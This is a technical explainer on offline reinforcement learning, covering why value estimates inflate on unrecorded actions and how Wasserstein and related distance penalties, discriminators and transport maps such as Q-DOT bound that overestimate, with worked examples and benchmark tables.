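# Distance penalties in offline reinforcement learning: pessimism against model error and distribution shift

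## What goes wrong when a policy is learned from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. In its usual, online form, the program acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, which older work calls batch reinforcement learning, the program must learn to make better decisions using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes. This is useful when new experiments are impossible or unwanted. A hospital, for example, cannot assign doses at random to see what happens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs and wants better prices without running new experiments. But any improvement on the recorded decisions involves decisions that are not in the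 dataset, so the program has no evidence to correct a wrong estimate of their value.

### States, actions and values

A dataset might contain a million logged time steps of a two-legged robot walking. At each step, the robot is in a state s (its joint angles, speeds and body tilt), takes an action a (a set of motor torques) and receives a reward r (perhaps the distance gained minus a penalty for energy use). It then moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). These probabilities are called the dynamics, and nobody knows them exactly. The dataset is a collection of these steps, called transitions and written (s, a, r, s′).

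A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and if each reward is at most 1, the return is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

Two functions predict the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the robot follows π. Q(s,a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

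Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Fitted Q-iteration turns the equation into a procedure. It starts from any guess at Q, computes the right-hand side for every logged transition, fits a new Q to those targets by least squares, and repeats. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes it as the theoretical prototype of Q-learning. Computing targets from the current estimate of Q is called bootstrapping. Torques are continuous, so a program cannot list them all to find the maximum. Actor-critic methods therefore train a policy network to output actions with high Q, and use its output instead of searching for the maximum.

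The behaviour policy β is whatever produced the dataset. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines it as the distribution of actions given the state in the dataset, so the definition still applies when several controllers and a human operator contributed data. Some methods also fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state s′ from the state s and action a, and train the policy partly on simulated steps. The model is often an ensemble of neural networks.

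### How the overestimate arises

Suppose the logged robot always used moderate hip torques. The regression then fits Q only at moderate torques, but the target for each transition contains a maximum over all torques at s′, including full torque, where the network extrapolates. Extrapolated values that are too low do no harm because the maximum excludes them, but it selects values that are too high. The inflated value becomes the target for (s,a), which is in the log, so the error spreads from an unrecorded action to a recorded one. At the next iteration, it spreads to the states that lead to s.

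A small calculation gives the size of the effect. Let a state offer ten unseen actions, each with true value 0, and let the errors in their estimated values be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased. The expected maximum of the ten is nevertheless about 1.54. If the same thing happens in every state, and b is the bias that the Q estimates already carry, one update changes it to

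b ← γ(b + 1.54).

Starting from zero, the bias is 1.5 after one update, about 15 after ten and about 97 after a hundred. It settles at 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01, about 152. For a robot that can earn at most 1 per step, this is larger than any return it could achieve. The bias scales with the spread of the errors and grows slowly with the number of unseen actions, from about 56 with two to 248 with a hundred. Errors in a real network are correlated and are not redrawn independently at every update, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the bias in practice.

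*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this problem extrapolation error and identified a less obvious cause. Even when the dataset contains the relevant state-action pairs, the regression gives most weight to regions where data are dense, which may not be where the new policy goes. The problem is easy to see in trained networks. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), recorded actions averaged 0.6 to 0.8 of the permitted maximum size, while the actions that maximised the learned Q were almost always at the edge of the permitted range.

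Value learning can fail even without overestimation from taking a maximum. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result in which the fitted procedure diverges while evaluating a single fixed policy, which involves no maximum, even with infinite data and a function class that contains the policy's true value function. It diverges because the Bellman update pushes intermediate estimates outside the function class. A penalty for straying from the data is meant to address a different problem.

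### Why the errors stay

An online learner makes the same mistakes and then acts on them. The robot tries full torque and falls over. The fall enters the data with its low reward, so the next fit lowers Q where it was too high. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes this as a form of self-correction that the offline setting lacks. Offline, the overestimated state-action pair never enters the regression, so training never directly reduces the error there, as *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) points out.

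A larger dataset does not necessarily help. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, known as a two-armed bandit. Action 1 has mean reward 1 and action 2 has mean reward 0, both with standard normal noise. The dataset contains N − 1 samples of action 1 and one sample of action 2, so increasing N does not improve the estimate for action 2. A learner that picks the action with the higher average reward has an expected loss of at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2. For large N, the expected loss is closer to 0.16, the probability that the single sample of action 2 exceeds 1.

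Early benchmarks showed the damage. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard online algorithm that learns from a store of past transitions, so it can run on a fixed dataset without any change. D4RL is a collection of recorded datasets with a normalised score on which a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Each of its "medium" datasets contains a million steps logged from a partly trained SAC policy. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020), which proposed a penalty on estimated model error, reproduces the scores of SAC trained on these datasets: −4.3 on halfcheetah, 0.8 on hopper and 0.9 on walker2d, three simulated running and hopping robots. These scores are about the same as a random policy's. Plain imitation, which copies the recorded actions and ignores reward, scored 36.1, 29.0 and 6.6.

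SAC did so even though it already takes the smaller of two Q estimates to hold down overestimation, as Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*. The SAC scores come without standard deviations, and scores alone do not identify a cause. The pattern also reverses on some datasets. On halfcheetah data logged from a random policy, SAC scored 30.5 and imitation scored 2.1. That data contains no good behavior to imitate, and random actions plausibly leave fewer gaps where maximizing over Q estimates could select an overestimated value. *SMAC* (2026) still calls value error the main problem that offline methods try to overcome.

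### A learned model moves the problem

One possible way around these problems is to learn the dynamics first. Predicting s′ from s and a is ordinary supervised learning, every transition supplies a full training signal, and the policy can then train in simulation. MBPO, a model-based algorithm built for online use, starts short simulated runs from recorded states and trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps.

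The maximisation remains, but it now ranges over policies inside the model and favours those that benefit from the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the robot can stay upright while leaning far forward at full torque, earning 0.5 more reward per step than any real gait. A policy that holds this lean collects an extra 0.5/0.01 = 50 in simulated return, but the real robot falls over. This is called model exploitation, and Yu and colleagues likewise say it is worse offline because no new data arrive to correct the dynamics. In their experiments, MBPO without a penalty scored 28.3, 4.9 and 12.7 on the three medium datasets, better than SAC on all three but worse than imitation on two.

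Q-learning on a log evaluates Q at recorded next states, so only the action can be new during training. A run simulated with a learned model also produces new states, which lets the policy learn about places the log never reached but gives it more opportunities to exploit errors. Without a model, the policy encounters unfamiliar states only once the robot is walking. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises earlier methods for guarding against unseen actions but ignoring unseen states.

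### Pessimism, and three distances

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the value estimate wherever the data give it little support. Online algorithms often do the opposite and add a bonus to uncertain actions, because trying them provides information. An offline algorithm cannot try them, so it subtracts a penalty instead.

In the two-armed example, Chen and colleagues subtract √(2 log(4A/δ)/n) from each action's average reward, where A is the number of actions, n is how often the action occurs in the data and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.1 and a thousand samples, the penalty is about 0.09 for the good action and 2.96 for the action seen only once. This reduces the chance of picking the wrong action from about 16 per cent to below 0.01 per cent.

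The general argument takes one line. Let R(a) be the true reward of an action and L(a) a lower bound that holds for every action. If â is the action with the highest lower bound and a* is the truly best action, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The loss is at most the amount by which the bound underestimates the value of the best action. This limit doesn't depend on how poorly the data cover the other actions. A log of competent walking can therefore be enough to learn to walk competently, even if it contains no somersaults.

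The same deduction reduces the bias computed earlier. If each state has one recorded action, also of true value 0, whose estimate has no error of its own, then subtracting 2 from the estimates of the ten unseen actions lowers the long-run bias from about 152 to about 8. Subtracting 3 lowers it to about 0.4. But the robot now also passes over an unseen action that is truly better, unless its estimated advantage exceeds the deduction.

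Counting works for two actions but not for a robot whose joint angles never repeat exactly, because nearly every pair (s,a) has a count of zero. A method can instead measure how far a pair is from the data. Many methods use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The choice of which two distributions to compare matters first.

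| Penalty | Learned side | Reference side | What is hard to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action penalty (weight α) | The policy's actions in a state | The behaviour policy's actions in the same state | β, if the log has few actions per state |
| Visitation penalty | The states and actions the policy visits | The states and actions in the data | The policy's visits, without running it |
| Model penalty (weight λ) | The next state that the dynamics model predicts | The next state under the true dynamics | The true dynamics, away from the data |

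Action, visitation and model penalties can disagree sharply. Consider a policy that matches β except for one step in a hundred, chosen at random. Its action penalty is small in every state, yet after a hundred steps 63 per cent of its runs contain at least one departure, and a single bad torque may be enough to put the robot in a posture that appears in no log. The visitation penalty reflects this drift, but a model penalty may stay small if the dynamics model happens to predict well in the new posture. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since their penalty follows the estimated size of the model error and does not treat all unfamiliar states and actions alike. Conversely, a policy identical to β has no action penalty, but a dynamics model fitted to too little data can still be wrong along its path.

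The phrase "divergence from a learned model" can mean three things. It can mean distance from a learned approximation of β, which Wu and colleagues call the cloned policy. Practitioners fit this approximation to the log because they rarely have β itself, and distance from it is an action penalty. The phrase can also mean that the policy leaves the region where the dynamics model had training data, which concerns visitation. Or it can mean the gap between the learned dynamics and the true ones, in which case the policy only determines the states and actions at which the gap matters.

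## What is the Wasserstein distance, and how does it bound an overestimated value?

Action, visitation and model penalties all measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The Wasserstein distance is one such measure. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible. If the errors in Q change gradually as the action changes, the Wasserstein distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones limits how much those errors can inflate the policy's estimated value.

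### Couplings, W1 and W2

Suppose that in one state the behaviour policy β sets the hip torque to 0.2 half the time and to 0.4 the other half, while the learned policy π uses 0.3 and 0.5 equally often. We can turn one distribution into the other in several ways. Pairing 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.4 with 0.5 moves the probability mass an average distance of 0.1, while pairing 0.2 with 0.5 and 0.4 with 0.3 moves it 0.2. Each pairing is a coupling, meaning a joint distribution over pairs (a,b) in which a alone follows π and b alone follows β. Drawing a and b independently is also a coupling, with an average distance of 0.15.

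W1 is the smallest average distance that any coupling achieves, and W2 does the same with squared distance:

W1(π,β) = min E[ d(a,b) ]

W2(π,β) = √( min E[ d(a,b)² ] )

Here d(a,b) is the distance between two actions. On a line, the coupling with the smallest average distance pairs the mass in order, so W1 is 0.1 in the example. A coupling may also split the mass at a single action. If π always used 0.3, half of its mass would go to 0.2 and half to 0.4.

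W2 is never smaller than W1, and it is more sensitive to rare, large moves. If β always uses zero torque, a policy that always uses 0.01 is at distance 0.01 from β by both measures. A policy that uses zero torque 99 per cent of the time and full torque (1) otherwise also has a W1 of 0.01, but its W2 is 0.1.

Because both distances are minima over couplings, any coupling gives an upper bound. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) uses this fact. Its policy and its model of β are both networks that turn random noise into an action. Feeding the same noise to both produces pairs of actions, which form a coupling, so the mean squared gap between the paired actions is at least W2². *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) uses the same pairing, but bounds the gap by a training loss multiplied by e^(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the behaviour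 network's velocity field. This factor is 7.4 for L = 1 and about 400 for L = 3, so a small loss guarantees a small distance only when L is small.

### The dual form and its relatives

W1 also has a limit from below. Let g be any function of the action with Lipschitz constant 1, so that g(a) − g(b) never exceeds d(a,b). For every coupling,

E_π[g] − E_β[g] = E[ g(a) − g(b) ] ≤ E[ d(a,b) ].

The left side does not depend on the coupling, so it is at most W1. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality adds that the best choice of g closes the gap completely:

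W1(π,β) = max over g with Lipschitz constant 1 of ( E_π[g] − E_β[g] ).

This is the dual form. It turns a search over couplings into a search over functions, which a neural network can do using samples. It also links the distance to values, because g can be a value function or the error in one. The corresponding bound for learned dynamics uses the same step.

The two forms together give a W1 of exactly 0.3 between two normal distributions with the same spread σ and means 0.3 apart, whatever the value of σ. Shifting every action by 0.3 is a coupling with an average distance of 0.3, so W1 is at most 0.3. The function g(a) = a has Lipschitz constant 1, and its means under the two distributions differ by 0.3, so W1 is at least 0.3.

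Changing the set of permitted functions gives other distances. For a set F, the integral probability metric is the largest value of |E_π[f] − E_β[f]| over all f in F. Functions with Lipschitz constant 1 give W1. Functions with values between −½ and ½ give total variation distance (some papers allow −1 to 1, which doubles it). Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses functions of norm at most 1 in a space that a kernel k defines, where k(a,b) measures the similarity of two actions. The maximum then has a closed form that needs only samples:

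MMD(π,β) = √( E[k(a,a′)] + E[k(b,b′)] − 2E[k(a,b)] ),

with a and a′ drawn independently from π, and b and b′ from β.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is not of this type. It averages a log-ratio of probabilities:

KL(π‖β) = E_π[ log( π(a)/β(a) ) ].

The KL divergence KL(π‖β) is infinite whenever π gives probability to actions to which β gives none, and swapping π and β generally changes its value. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared difference between the means divided by 2σ². The table compares the four measures for means 0.3 apart, using a Gaussian kernel of width 1 for MMD.

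| Spread σ | W1 | Total variation | MMD | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 50 |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 5,000 |

Logged controllers are often nearly deterministic, so the bottom rows are realistic. In those rows, a modest change in torque produces an enormous KL penalty, and total variation is already at its maximum. MMD behaves like W1 in this example because the kernel is wide compared with the gap. For larger gaps it levels off, and two deterministic policies have an MMD of about 1.41 whether their actions are 3 or 6 apart.

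### What a metric adds

If β always uses a torque of 0.50, then a policy that always uses 0.51 and a policy that always uses −1 are equally far from it in total variation (1) and in KL (infinite). Their W1 distances from β are 0.01 and 1.5. *Flow Q-Learning* sorts penalties by whether they depend on the distance between actions, and calls W2 "metric-aware" because it does. KL doesn't, since it would stay the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the actions. For the normal distributions, KL does grow with the gap between the torques, but it measures that gap in units of β's spread, which reflects how consistent the logged controller was and not how much the two torques differ in effect.

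*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), gives this as the main reason to use transport distances offline. Its example is a robot arm whose log contains forward moves of 4 cm and 5 cm in some state. A forward move of 4.5 cm is not in the log but lies between the two recorded moves, while a backward move of 1 cm is far from both. If the log contains the two forward moves equally often, the W1 distance from the recorded moves is 0.5 cm for the 4.5 cm move and 5.5 cm for the backward move. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (Omura, Mukuta and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that measures built on probability ratios can become unstable when the policy's actions and the recorded ones do not overlap.

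The theory does not specify the distance d, however, so the user has to choose it. If the arm's action also includes a gripper command between 0 and 1, then fully opening the gripper adds as much distance as a 1 cm move when the log is in centimetres, and as much as a 1 m move when it is in metres. Zhu and colleagues recommend putting such units on a common scale, and they consider it more important for the distance to reflect the task than to be Euclidean by default. They also warn that a small distance to the data does not show that an action is safe or valuable, so Q is still needed to identify the best of the nearby actions.

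According to the survey, transport distances help when the two distributions barely overlap and when distance between actions means something for the task. When the distributions already overlap well, KL is usually informative enough and takes less compute. When the actions have no meaningful geometry, the extra computation adds little, and transport estimates from small batches are biased and noisy regardless. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison in which simple nearness measures matched optimal transport at assigning rewards to unlabelled data. That task differs from penalising a policy, but the result suggests that some of the benefit comes from having a sensible distance and not from finding the optimal coupling.

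### From a distance to a bound on overestimation

Let Q̂ be the learned value function and Q the true one for policy π. Write the error as e(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a), which is positive where the learner overestimates. Fix a state, and suppose that e has Lipschitz constant L in the action. For any coupling of π and β,

E_π[e] − E_β[e] = E[ e(s,a) − e(s,b) ] ≤ L · E[ d(a,b) ].

Choosing the cheapest coupling gives

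E_π[e] ≤ E_β[e] + L · W1(π,β).

So the mean overestimate under the policy is at most the mean overestimate on the recorded actions plus L times the Wasserstein distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. If the mean error on the data is 0.1 and L = 10, a policy at distance 0.05 can have a mean overestimate of up to 0.6, and a policy at distance 0.5 can have one of up to 5.1. A tighter bound requires further assumptions, because some error functions reach this one exactly. This happens, for example, when the error is 0.1 at a single recorded action and rises by 10 per unit of distance from it.

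Other distances give bounds of the same form under other assumptions. If we know only that |e| never exceeds M, the mean error can rise by at most 2M times the total variation distance. For the walking robot, whose return lies between 0 and 100, M is 100. With the normal distributions above, this bound is 77 at σ = 0.3. At the two smaller spreads it is 200, which is uninformative because the mean error could never rise by more than that anyway. Under the Lipschitz assumption, the bound is 3 in every row. KL has the same weakness as total variation. The standard conversion, Pinsker's inequality, bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which is 5 in the middle row, although total variation can never exceed 1. W1 therefore gives useful bounds for distributions that do not overlap, but only if the error really is smooth.

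The bound also explains the form of the action penalty. Moving terms across gives

E_π[Q̂] − L · W1(π,β) ≤ E_π[Q] + E_β[e].

If the penalty weight α equals L, the penalised estimate is a lower bound on the policy's true value in that state, up to the error on the data. A smaller weight may remove only part of the overestimate. With α = 4 in the example, the value of a policy at distance 0.5 could still be overestimated by 3.1. A weight above L also gives a lower bound, but one that is more pessimistic than necessary.

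As in the general argument for pessimism, maximising a lower bound limits the loss, and here the limit depends on distance. Consider a single decision with no later consequences, so that Q is simply the expected reward. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised estimate and π* any other policy. Applying the Lipschitz bound once to each of them gives

E_π̂[Q] ≥ E_π*[Q] − 2L · W1(π*,β).

The error on the data cancels because it shifts both estimates equally. With L = 10, the learner's value is at most 1 below that of a rival at distance 0.05 from the data, but it may be as much as 10 below that of a rival at distance 0.5.

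In practice L is unknown, and most penalties of this kind treat it as a setting to tune. Zhu and colleagues do the same in a method that trains an agent on a sequence of practice goals. They describe an analogous inequality, in which the return on one set of goals is at least the return on another minus L times the transport distance between the two sets.

Many methods, including the one by Omura and colleagues, subtract αW2² instead. For any distance w, αw² is at least Lw − L²/(4α), so the penalised estimate can exceed the true value by up to L²/(4α) more than with the linear penalty Lw. With L = 10, that is 2.5 for α = 10 and 0.25 for α = 100. The squared penalty is too small close to the data. At distance 0.05 and α = 10, it is 0.025, while the bound requires a penalty of 0.5.

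*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) obtains a lower bound on value without using a distance. It adds a term to the training of Q that lowers its values under a chosen distribution of actions, so that the policy's expected value under the learned Q is at most the true one. A variant with a tighter bound adds another term that raises the values of recorded actions. Both versions avoid choosing a metric, but they also give up the information that 4.5 cm lies between 4 cm and 5 cm.

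### Small error on the recorded actions

The derivation starts from the mean error on the data, which can be small even when the individual errors are large, because they can cancel. Suppose β uses torques of −1 and +1 equally often, with errors of −9.9 and +10.1. The mean error is 0.1, and the error changes by 10 per unit of torque, so L = 10 as before. A policy that always picks +1 overestimates its value by 10.1. W1 accounts for this because half of the mass has to move a distance of 2, so W1 is 1 and the limit is 0.1 + 10 × 1 = 10.1, exactly the overestimate.

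If the error were at most 0.1 at each recorded action, the same policy would be in no danger, and a penalty of 10 for choosing one of two recorded actions would be a waste. Under this stronger assumption, the distance to the nearest recorded action is enough. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take this route. They measure the distance from the pair (s, π(s)) to the nearest pair anywhere in the dataset, with a weight w on differences between states. If this distance is at most ε in every state, they conclude that the value of the policy's action differs from the value of the behaviour policy's action by at most

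K_Q ε ( (K_β + 2)/w + 1 ),

where K_Q and K_β are the Lipschitz constants of Q and of the behaviour policy. With K_Q = 10, K_β = 1, w = 2 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 1.25. The authors apply it to the learned Q and to the true Q, add the premise that the two agree on the behaviour policy's actions, and infer that they also roughly agree on the policy's action.

The inequality as stated covers any action the behaviour policy β might take, which cannot hold in general. If the data contain torques of −1 and +1 in the same state, a policy that always picks +1 is at distance zero from the data, yet Q may well differ between the two torques. The result makes sense when β takes essentially one action per state. When the data contain different actions for the same state, we have to compare the policy's action with the nearest recorded action, not with any action β might have taken.

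There is a further difficulty with assuming a small error on the data: because of bootstrapping, that error depends on the policy as well. Fan and Ramadge (2021), in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, follow this through all later steps. They study online training from a growing store of past transitions, but their bound concerns evaluation on stored data, which is also the offline problem. The mean absolute error on the stored data is at most some sampling terms plus

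( Bellman error + 2L · W1 ) / (1 − γ).

The Bellman error is the average mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation on the stored transitions, and W1 is averaged over the stored states. The factor 2 appears because Q̂ and Q are each assumed to have Lipschitz constant L, so their difference can change up to twice as fast as either one.

With L = 10 and γ = 0.99, an average W1 of 0.05 contributes 100, the most return the walking robot could earn. To reduce the contribution to 1, W1 would have to be 0.0005. The sampling terms shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, but they still exceed 700 for a thousand episodes, rewards of at most 1 and 90 per cent confidence. These figures are worst cases rather than forecasts, and they show which quantities matter and how quickly a long horizon magnifies them. They also give a reason to subtract the penalty inside the bootstrapped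 target as well as when choosing the policy. If the target at each next state contains −L · W1, the deduction cancels the largest overestimate that the policy's new actions could introduce there, and only the Bellman error accumulates.

### A finite and preferably small L

Whether the true Q is smooth depends on the task. Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, quote a condition from 2010. Let L_r be the Lipschitz constant of the reward, L_P the most that the next-state distribution moves (in W1) per unit change in state or action, and L_π the most that the policy's actions move per unit change in state. Changing an action by one unit alters the immediate reward by at most L_r and shifts the next state by at most L_P. The policy then reacts to the shifted state, so the next Q changes by at most L_P(1 + L_π) times Q's own constant. Solving for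 that constant gives

L_Q = L_r / ( 1 − γ L_P (1 + L_π) ),

provided that the denominator is positive. With γ = 0.99, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.1, the constant is 2.2 for L_P = 0.5 and about 50 for L_P = 0.9. For L_P = 1 the condition fails and the formula gives no limit. A two-legged robot on the point of tipping over magnifies small differences in posture, which is precisely that case. Fan and Ramadge describe the same contrast informally. A good policy corrects a disturbed action within a few steps and keeps L small, whereas under a policy that never recovers, L can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

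The learned Q̂ must also be smooth. Ran and colleagues regard this as easy to satisfy, since the usual neural networks are Lipschitz functions. But this guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is finite, and with a constant of 1,000, a distance of 0.05 could produce an overestimate of 50. *BRAC+* (2021) argues that staying near the behaviour policy is not sufficient, because training does not control the slope of Q̂ near the recorded actions. If the slope is steep, a small step away from the data raises the estimated value a lot, and bootstrapping can compound the overestimate without limit. The paper therefore penalises large gradients of Q̂ as well as the distance. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (2022) derives an upper limit on the gradient of the learned Q from much the same quantities as the formula above, including how fast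 the reward changes with the action and how strongly one action affects the policy's next one.

L also depends on the chosen metric. Multiplying all distances by ten divides L by ten and leaves L · W1 unchanged, but reweighting parts of the action does change the product. Suppose the error can change by 10 per unit of hip torque and by only 0.1 per unit of ankle torque, and the policy differs from β by 0.5 in ankle torque alone. Under Euclidean distance, L is about 10, so the bound on the rise in error is 5. A metric that counts each unit of hip torque as 10 and each unit of ankle torque as 0.1 has L = 1 and W1 = 0.05, so the bound is 0.05. In a good metric, equal distances correspond to roughly equal possible changes in error, but finding one takes knowledge of the task that the dataset may not contain.

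### States like those in the data

Everything above compares actions within one state. Averaged over the dataset, the bound covers the recorded states but not the states that the new policy will reach. The result by Fan and Ramadge has the same limit, because it is also an average over states that past policies visited. If a posture never appears in the logs, β has no recorded actions there, and any fitted version of β is an extrapolation. The policy can match that extrapolation exactly, so that W1 is zero, and the error in Q can still be arbitrarily large.

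## How is a policy trained to stay near the recorded actions?

To train a policy with a penalty of α times a distance, subtracted from the estimated value, a program needs the size of the distance and the direction in which it shrinks for every state in every batch. A robot's log usually holds only one action for each state, so the program cannot collect several of β's actions there to compare with the policy's. One early method trained an extra network to estimate the distance. More recent methods pair each of the policy's actions with an action from the data, or from a model of the data, and penalise the gap between the two.

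### Two places to subtract the penalty

In 2019, Wu and colleagues built a framework called behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC) to compare the penalties that researchers had proposed up to then. BRAC works with any measure of distance. Write D(s) for the distance between π and β in state s. In the value-penalty form, the program fits Q by least squares to the target

r + γ ( Q̄(s′,a′) − α D(s′) ),

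where a′ is an action that the policy draws in s′ and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of Q. It then adjusts the policy to maximise

E_π[ Q(s,a) ] − α D(s).

The policy-only form keeps this second objective but drops the penalty from the target.

Suppose α = 4 and the policy stays at distance 0.1 from β in every state. Both forms deduct 0.4 for the current step when they update the policy. With the value penalty, Q also contains the deductions for all later steps, which add up to 0.99 × 0.4/0.01, or about 40. These later deductions steer the policy away from states where it would later have to depart from the recorded actions. The value penalty also lowers every bootstrapped target, where overestimates would otherwise accumulate.

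### Estimating W1 with a discriminator

BRAC estimates W1 through its dual form, using a network called the discriminator as g, the function with Lipschitz constant 1. The network takes a state and an action and outputs a number. Training raises this number on the policy's actions and lowers it on the recorded actions from the same states, and the difference between the two averages is the estimate of W1. The policy update then reduces α times that difference. This method doesn't require fitting a model of β, and one recorded action per state can be enough because the network generalises between similar states.

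Without a limit on the slope of g, training could make the difference arbitrarily large. BRAC therefore subtracts a gradient penalty from the discriminator's objective:

5 · E[ max(0, |∇g| − 1)² ],

where ∇g is the gradient with respect to the action. The penalty is zero as long as the slope is at most 1, but it does not strictly forbid steeper slopes. If the policy's torques are the recorded ones shifted by w, and g has a constant slope k, the discriminator's objective is kw − 5(k − 1)² for k above 1. The best slope is 1 + w/10, so a true distance of 0.3 comes out as 0.309 and a distance of 2 as 2.4.

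A badly trained discriminator is a bigger problem than this slight exaggeration. If its slope has only reached 0.5, the estimate is half the true distance and the penalty is half what it should be. The discriminator is most likely to be undertrained just after the policy has moved somewhere new, when the penalty matters most. If the discriminator slopes the wrong way, the penalty pushes the policy further from the data. BRAC updates the discriminator three times for every policy update, which Wu and colleagues found worked better than updating it once.

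Their experiments used four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot, they partially trained a SAC policy and logged five datasets of 1 million transitions each. One dataset came from that policy alone. The other four each contained 40 per cent transitions from the policy with added noise, 40 per cent from the policy without noise and 20 per cent from random actions. They compared four estimators, which were MMD and KL with a fitted model of β, and KL and W1 with a discriminator. The following table shows the published returns averaged over the five datasets, with the value penalty first and the policy-only form second.

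| Estimator | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, fitted β | 2,684 / 2,412 | 6,300 / 6,168 | 2,036 / 1,902 | 3,090 / 2,857 |
| KL, fitted β | 2,561 / 2,233 | 6,169 / 6,074 | 2,389 / 2,040 | 3,096 / 2,860 |
| KL, discriminator | 2,411 / 2,152 | 6,193 / 6,035 | 1,908 / 1,790 | 3,147 / 2,877 |
| W1, discriminator | 2,487 / 2,284 | 5,987 / 5,943 | 1,957 / 1,983 | 2,795 / 2,689 |
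| Partly trained policy | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |

No estimator was consistently best, and all of them clearly improved on the partly trained policy. The value penalty did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but never by more than about 17 per cent. W1 did not have the highest average on any robot with either form of penalty. The discriminator may partly explain this, since both estimators that used one were more sensitive to their settings.

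Wu and colleagues suggest that the choice of divergence mattered little because noise in the logged policy mostly adds variety to the states visited, not to the actions taken in any one state. If β is narrow in every state, all four divergences favour much the same policies, and tuning α separately for each one removes the differences in scale. They tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength for each variant and robot, and picked the best by running the policies in the simulator, which a real offline user can't do. At test time, each policy sampled ten actions and executed the one with the highest Q, so the executed actions were more extreme than those the penalty had constrained.

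### Moving the recorded actions

When Omura and colleagues tried the discriminator on D4RL in 2025, it was unstable and failed to learn many of the tasks. Their method, Q-DOT, uses no discriminator. It learns a map T that moves each recorded action a to a nearby action with a higher Q-value, and the moved actions make up the new policy.

Pairing each recorded action with its moved version is a coupling, so the mean squared length of the moves is at least W2². To make the two equal, Q-DOT uses Yann Brenier's 1991 theorem. If β has a density, exactly one map turns β into π while minimizing the mean squared length of the moves, and this map is the gradient of a convex function. Conversely, any map that is the gradient of a convex function minimizes this length for the distribution it produces.

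On a line, the converse holds because the slope of a convex function never decreases, so T keeps the actions in order, as the optimal coupling does. In the earlier example, where recorded torques of 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0.5, the suboptimal pairing moves 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.3. This reverses the order, so the map cannot be the gradient of a convex function.

In several dimensions, suppose that T moves x to Tx and y to Ty. Swapping the two destinations changes the total squared cost by

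2 (x − y)·(Tx − Ty),

which is never negative if T is the gradient of a convex function. The same holds for longer chains of swaps, so no rearrangement is cheaper.

Q-DOT represents the convex function with an input-convex neural network. Each layer adds up the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, adds a linear function of the input and applies a convex, non-decreasing function to the result. Every one of these operations preserves convexity, so the network's output is convex in the action at every moment of training, whatever the weights. Its gradient with respect to the action is T(s,a). The objective is to maximise

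E[ Q(s,T(s,a)) − α |a − T(s,a)|² ]

over the recorded pairs (s,a). If Q rises by 10 per unit of torque and α = 20, the best move is 10/(2 × 20) = 0.25.

The convexity requirement does not exclude the best map. Without it, the best destination for a recorded action a would be the action b with the largest Q(s,b) − α|a − b|². Since |a|² does not depend on b, the same b also attains the maximum in

h(a) = max over b of ( Q(s,b) − α|b|² + 2α a·b ).

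For each b, the expression in brackets is linear in a, so h is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Its gradient is 2α times the best b. The ideal map is therefore the gradient of a convex function for any Q, and an ordinary network trained on the same objective would have the same ideal map. The advantage of the input-convex network is that the penalty equals W2² throughout training, even before the map is good.

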